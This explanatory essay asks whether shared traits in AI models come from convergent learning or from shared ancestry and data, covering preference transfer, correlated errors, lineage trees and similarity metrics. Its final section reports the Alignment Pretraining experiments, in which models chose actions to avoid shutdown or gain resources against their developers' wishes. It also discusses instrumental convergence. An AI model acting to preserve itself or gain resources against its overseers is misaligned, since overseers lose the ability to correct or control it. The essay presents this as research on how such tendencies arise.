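The preference passed even between Pythia and OLMo, which also differ in architecture. But the effect was far weaker than within one model. The medians also leave out the students that failed, so a typical attempt to pass a preference between different models achieved even less than the table shows. Some attempts did better, including one with a gain of 61 points between two Pythia models that differed in both initial weights and data order.

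The signal can be as crude as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that kept the same frequencies. Within the same model, these random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Numbers are also an unusually poor way to transmit preferences. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. Copying through everyday text could therefore be stronger than the table suggests.

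This makes the ancestry of models a network instead of a tree. An animal lineage usually branches off from a single parent lineage, so biologists can count independent origins by following the branches back. A language model might start from one company's published weights, then train on answers from another company's model and on web pages that several more models helped to write. Bacteria pose a similar problem because they can pick up genes from unrelated neighbours. Two models with different makers, architectures and initial weights could both have acquired a trait from the same teacher model, and counting them as two origins would overstate the evidence for convergence. Copying can also be lopsided, as Tang and colleagues found when some versions of a model passed on preferences well but acquired them poorly, and others did the reverse.

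### Shared mistakes

Shared wrong answers may be better evidence of a common source than shared right ones. If two students both write that seven times eight is 56, they have probably each learned to multiply, but if both write 54, a teacher might wonder whether one copied from the other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers in two large sets of multiple-choice results. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

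Random choice is a weak baseline, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong answers tempting, and two students who had never met would often choose the same one. Kim and colleagues have stronger evidence in their finding that models from the same company agreed more often on their mistakes, as did models with the same architecture where they could check this. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but it is hard to see how they could match so closely without some connection.

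Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after accounting for company and architecture. A defender of convergence would expect this, because if good models approach the same best way of predicting, their remaining errors should come from misleading evidence. But accurate models also tend to have been trained on more of the same internet text, and some may have learned from the same teacher models. Kim and colleagues' analysis didn't include training data or distillation, so it can't separate the two explanations. Errors in the answer key would also increase the measured agreement, since two good models would then give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

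Usama and Chang found a similar pattern inside the models. Representations were more alike on problems that most models failed than on problems that most solved, with CKA scores of 0.897 and 0.830. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on the failed problems, at 0.645 against 0.584. These gaps are small, but they don't fit well with the view that models become alike because they represent reality correctly. In mathematics, however, the models were more alike on the problems that most of them solved, perhaps because arithmetic allows few correct methods. This exception fits the biological analogy fairly well, since convergence should be strongest where there are few good solutions.

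### Convergence without natural concepts

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the essay that compares sharks and dolphins with AI, has since proposed a position between the two camps. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (Kulveit, 2026), he accepts that different learners arrive at the same concepts when they face similar data and similar pressures. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that these concepts are features of the world, but Kulveit argues that the agreement alone doesn't show this. It might instead depend on something the learners share, such as their senses, the scale at which they live or the human text they read. He expects visiting aliens to have arithmetic and the concept of a solid object, but to share our concepts of chairs and promises only if they had studied Earth or learned from human data.

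Kulveit's main example is a classifier that recognises apples. On ordinary photographs it agrees with people almost perfectly, but someone can add a faint, carefully calculated pattern to a picture of an apple and the classifier will label it a toaster. Its concept of an apple matches ours only on the kinds of photographs it was likely to be given. Kulveit then describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers to give the same answer for a picture at several resolutions at once. An attacker could fool these classifiers only by making changes that people could understand, such as giving a cloud a dark outline so that its white areas looked like snow on a mountain. Kulveit concludes that even when the training data is pictures from the internet, human-like visual concepts emerge only if the architecture imposes the right constraint.

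A defender of natural abstractions could instead argue that Fort and colleagues may have removed an obstacle to learning the natural concept. They built into the classifier the fact that an apple remains an apple when it is farther away, which is a fact about apples and light as much as about architecture.

One defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis replied to Kulveit's essay that the pressures that matter are close to universal, because every mind has to predict well and use time and memory efficiently. If those pressures are enough, convergence under similar pressures still counts as convergence. The same commenter conceded that if learners need to share more than this, the hypothesis becomes too weak to be interesting. Another defender argued that wings evolved repeatedly because physics limits how anything can fly, so the convergence and the physical law are aspects of the same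 phenomenon.

The wing argument is persuasive for concepts constrained by physics, but weaker for the many concepts that models learn from human writing. People wrote that text, so a regularity in it may reflect their habits rather than anything a non-human mind would need to know. *The Plan*, a 2025 update on natural-abstraction research, proposes looking for convergence across different architectures and datasets, which would help to show how much learners must have in common to converge.

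Kulveit cares about the distinction mainly because of moral concepts. Some people hope that a capable model trained on human data will acquire a natural concept of goodness close enough to ours to be trusted. If models converge on that concept only under narrow conditions, a model could agree with us in nearly every ordinary case and still go wrong when it pursued its own version of goodness hard. The defender who called the pressures close to universal doesn't dispute this, and guesses that the human concept of goodness is not a natural abstraction.

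## How to tell convergence from common descent

Researchers can count how many times a trait arose separately, subtract the similarity that chance would produce, compare models that have as little in common as possible, or retrain models without the suspected source of the trait. None of these tests is enough alone.

### Counting independent origins

In 1889, Francis Galton noted that societies with a common history are not independent of one another, as *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) recounts. Two societies may share a custom because both inherited it from a common ancestor or because one borrowed it from the other, so a survey contains fewer independent observations than societies. Researchers now call this Galton's problem. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) likewise warns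 that individual language models are not independent systems.

Suppose ten models share a trait that any model has a 0.3 probability of acquiring by chance, and the rival explanation is a pressure that guarantees the trait. If the ten models acquired it independently, chance would give all ten the trait with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006, while the pressure would do so with probability 1. The evidence then favours the pressure by about 170,000 to 1. If all ten inherited the trait from one parent model, the chance explanation requires only one acquisition, and the evidence favours the pressure by just 1/0.3, or about 3.3 to 1. If the trait arose independently three times among the ten, the ratio is 1/0.3³, or about 37 to 1.

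Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, shows how much accounting for a family tree can change correlations in real data. Languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. Across 1,182 languages, the correlation was 0.39 when Jäger treated each language as a separate observation. Once the analysis included a family tree, changes in the number of speakers were essentially uncorrelated with changes in the number of sounds (−0.04). The pattern remained only between whole families, and Jäger attributes it to geography and historical accident. Languages that use prefixes rather than suffixes also tend to put words like "in" and "under" before the noun, and this correlation stayed clearly positive when the family tree was included, though it fell from 0.79 to 0.35.

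To do the same for AI, researchers need a family tree of models, but many developers don't publish how they made their models. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) was an early attempt to infer such a tree from outputs alone. It borrows a measure from population genetics, treating the opening of a text as a gene and a model's continuation as a variant of that gene. Models that often continue the same openings in the same way count as close relatives. The paper applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. The method grouped them largely by known family and correctly reconstructed the branching of five models descended from Mistral's.

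Output-based methods still make many mistakes. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assigned models to their documented families with 59.5% accuracy, compared with 18.4% by chance. These methods may also miss the direction of descent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes an existing test that can detect that one of two models derives from the other, but can't determine which came first.

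A tree built from similar outputs also can't show whether ancestry made them similar. Unrelated models that had converged would appear closely related. The tree in *LLM DNA* (2025), for example, roughly follows release dates from 2023 to 2025, but models from the same year might be alike because their makers used similar methods and web pages. Jäger reduces this problem by building the language tree from basic vocabulary and then using it to study other traits. AI researchers could likewise build a tree from one kind of behaviour and use it to study another. Even a correct tree would leave out borrowing, such as distillation between models from different families. Jäger's analysis also omits borrowing.

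Interpreting the count also requires knowing how likely the trait was to appear by chance. If that probability were 0.9 instead of 0.3, ten fully independent origins would favour a pressure by only 2.9 to 1.

### Subtracting chance similarity

Allard and Kumar's example of cows and echolocating bats showed why a similarity score needs a control. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* provides one for neural networks and identifies two reasons why bigger models can get higher similarity scores even when the models are unrelated.

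One reason is width, the number of artificial neurons in a layer. CKA compares similarities between inputs, including each input's similarity to itself. In a very wide layer of random activity, different inputs have almost nothing in common, so only the self-similarities are large. Two unrelated wide networks therefore produce much the same pattern of similarities. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the size of this effect. If two unrelated models each vary equally along 100 independent directions, their average CKA over 1,024 inputs is 100/1,023, or about 0.10. With 500 directions it is about 0.49. Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level doesn't depend on width. With ten neighbours per input, that level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

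The other reason is that deeper models have more layers to compare. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 144.

Gröger and colleagues measure both effects by shuffling which caption belongs to which picture while leaving each model's activity unchanged, so any remaining similarity must be accidental. They repeat this many times, searching again for the best pair of layers each time. They then set the new zero at a similarity score that most shuffles fall below. If that threshold is 0.3, a raw score of 0.4 becomes (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.14.

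Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, their representations matched those of the vision models more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore replaced the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with a weaker one, named after Aristotle, that models converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on one overall arrangement.

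This correction may remove too much from CKA. Suppose the best-matching pair of layers scores 0.5 with a chance level of 0.1, while another pair scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.4. The shuffled maximum will be close to 0.4, so the procedure subtracts the second pair's chance level from the first pair's score. Shi and colleagues found that this can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that convergence on an overall arrangement remains an open question. Their results don't establish the original claim, because scaling the models' activity differently changed one family's correlation from 0.70 to −1.00.

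Shuffling can rule out chance similarity but not shared ancestry. The similarity between a student model and the teacher it was distilled from would easily beat the shuffled baseline. So would the similarity between two models that detected only which of Usama and Chang's four benchmarks a problem came from. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that grouped inputs need a stricter method, with shuffling only within each group.

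### Comparing distant lineages

Similar eyes in squid and humans are better evidence of convergence than similar eyes in humans and chimpanzees, because distant relatives inherit less in common. Among AI models, one of the most distant pairs is a vision model trained without text and a language model trained without images. Their training data, architectures and objectives can all differ.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) re-examined the best-known evidence from such pairs. One of the colleagues, Alexei Efros, had already questioned the Wikipedia captions. They compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA. Among 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions, the models shared an average of 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Among 15 million pictures and captions from the web, they shared 0.8%.

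A vision model and a language model agree more easily when the collection is small. If it contains only a few cars, both will probably match a car with another car. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are reasonable. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so having more items to choose from does not by itself explain the fall in overlap between vision and language models.

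Even 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for ten neighbours among 15 million, so the resemblance is not accidental. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this disagreement. Huh and colleagues found that richer captions brought language models closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this with captions of up to 500 words, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Even then, language and vision models agreed on the full ordering of distances between pictures only 51% to 58% as much as two vision models did.

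Shi and colleagues object that the overlap falls at least partly because the scale of the comparison changes. Ten neighbours among 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten among 1,024, so they are harder to match. They measured the overlap while enlarging a collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures. Each doubling would halve the overlap expected by chance. It cut the measured overlap by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14% between pairs of vision models, and by about 1% between copies of one language model trained from different random starts.

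This reply makes the fall less surprising, but it doesn't show that the fine detail agrees. The order of the results also fits common sources rather well, since the models that shared the most in how they were made kept the most agreement in fine detail. Coarse agreement between vision and language models is therefore the better candidate for convergence.

But human choices link even these models. In the test, a person decided what was worth mentioning in each Wikipedia picture. The captions didn't add any structure to the vision model, but they limited the comparison to things that people notice and name. Human choices also shaped the training data, because people chose which photographs to take and upload, and people wrote the text, often about the same things. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect overlapping internet data to produce broad agreement on categories.

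Researchers could weaken this link by using pictures that nobody chose to take, such as frames from a camera on a timer. They can't do the same for text, because a language model has to learn from language. Comparing pictures with text can rule out a shared image collection or a shared parent model, but it can't show that a mind that learned from no human data would form the same categories.

### Removing the suspected source

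A more direct test is to remove the suspected source, train a new model and see whether the trait returns. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the way language models represent numbers. Each number from 0 to 999 has a list of values inside the model. Parts of these lists repeat as the numbers go up, so the lists for 13, 23 and 33 are partly alike. A Fourier transform, which measures how strong each repeating pattern is, shows spikes for those that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers.

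Fu and colleagues found these spikes in every language-trained model they examined, across very different architectures. They also found them in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved. People write round numbers more often than nearby ones, and that alone produces the spikes. A researcher who saw only the models could easily have taken the spikes as evidence that the models had all learned something about arithmetic.

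To see whether a model had learned something more useful, Fu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read a number's last digit from its representation. A score of 0 means guessing and 100 means no mistakes. They then trained new models on two altered versions of the text. In one, they gave each passage the numbers from another passage, which kept the sequences of numbers but separated them from the surrounding words. In the other, they replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. They also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the original text. All the conditions in the table produced the spikes.

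| Model and training text | Score for reading the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer (the usual design for language models), original text | 85.4 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between passages | 28.8 |
| Transformer, numbers drawn at random | about 0 |
| LSTM, original text | about 2 |
| No model, only the frequency of each number | about 3 |

The spikes remain when only the frequencies are kept, so they come from the text. The readable digits depend on how numbers occur with words and with one another, and on the model's design. Two newer kinds of recurrent network also learned them, and the LSTM could too once Fu and colleagues added shortcuts that carry information past a layer. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also matters, since switching it lowered the transformer's score from 85.4 to 72.1.

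The best evidence for convergence comes from models that never read human prose. Fu and colleagues trained models only on sums with numbers of up to nine digits, and the same readable patterns appeared with both optimisers. When they wrote the sums in base 15, the patterns repeated every 3, 5 and 15 numbers instead. When the sums were short enough for each number to be a single unit of input, the result varied with the optimiser and the random start. The trait can arise without English text, but only when the task requires it, and its form depends on the number system people choose.

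Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, applied the same approach to behaviour. Language models' training data contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, so the models might behave that way because they have learned that this is what an AI is supposed to do. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unfriendly portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. The filter flagged about 9% of the main training data. Two other models were trained on the unfiltered data plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

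The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. The misaligned action went against what the assistant's developers wanted but offered something useful for many goals, such as survival or resources. One set of questions came from articles and had matching invented documents, while the other came from textbooks and had none. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training to make the models helpful or safe.

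| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affects these choices, though the size of the effect is less certain because Tice and colleagues had the resources to train only one model in each condition. If many companies' models chose to avoid shutdown, their shared training text would be a serious alternative explanation to instrumental convergence.

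The remaining 31% can't simply be attributed to instrumental convergence. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so some of it could be confusion. The filtered model had also read about people and animals that fight to survive, hide their intentions and seek power. It could have applied those patterns to an AI assistant without reasoning that survival would serve a goal.

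A rate of zero wouldn't refute instrumental convergence either, because the theory concerns capable agents that plan, and these were small models answering one question at a time. Agents that pursue different goals over many steps would provide a better test, especially if they had never learned from accounts of self-preservation. If they resisted being switched off only when it would defeat their goal, planning would explain their behaviour better than imitation. Removing every account of self-preservation from human writing would leave little to train on, so researchers may have to run this test on agents that learn in simulated worlds.
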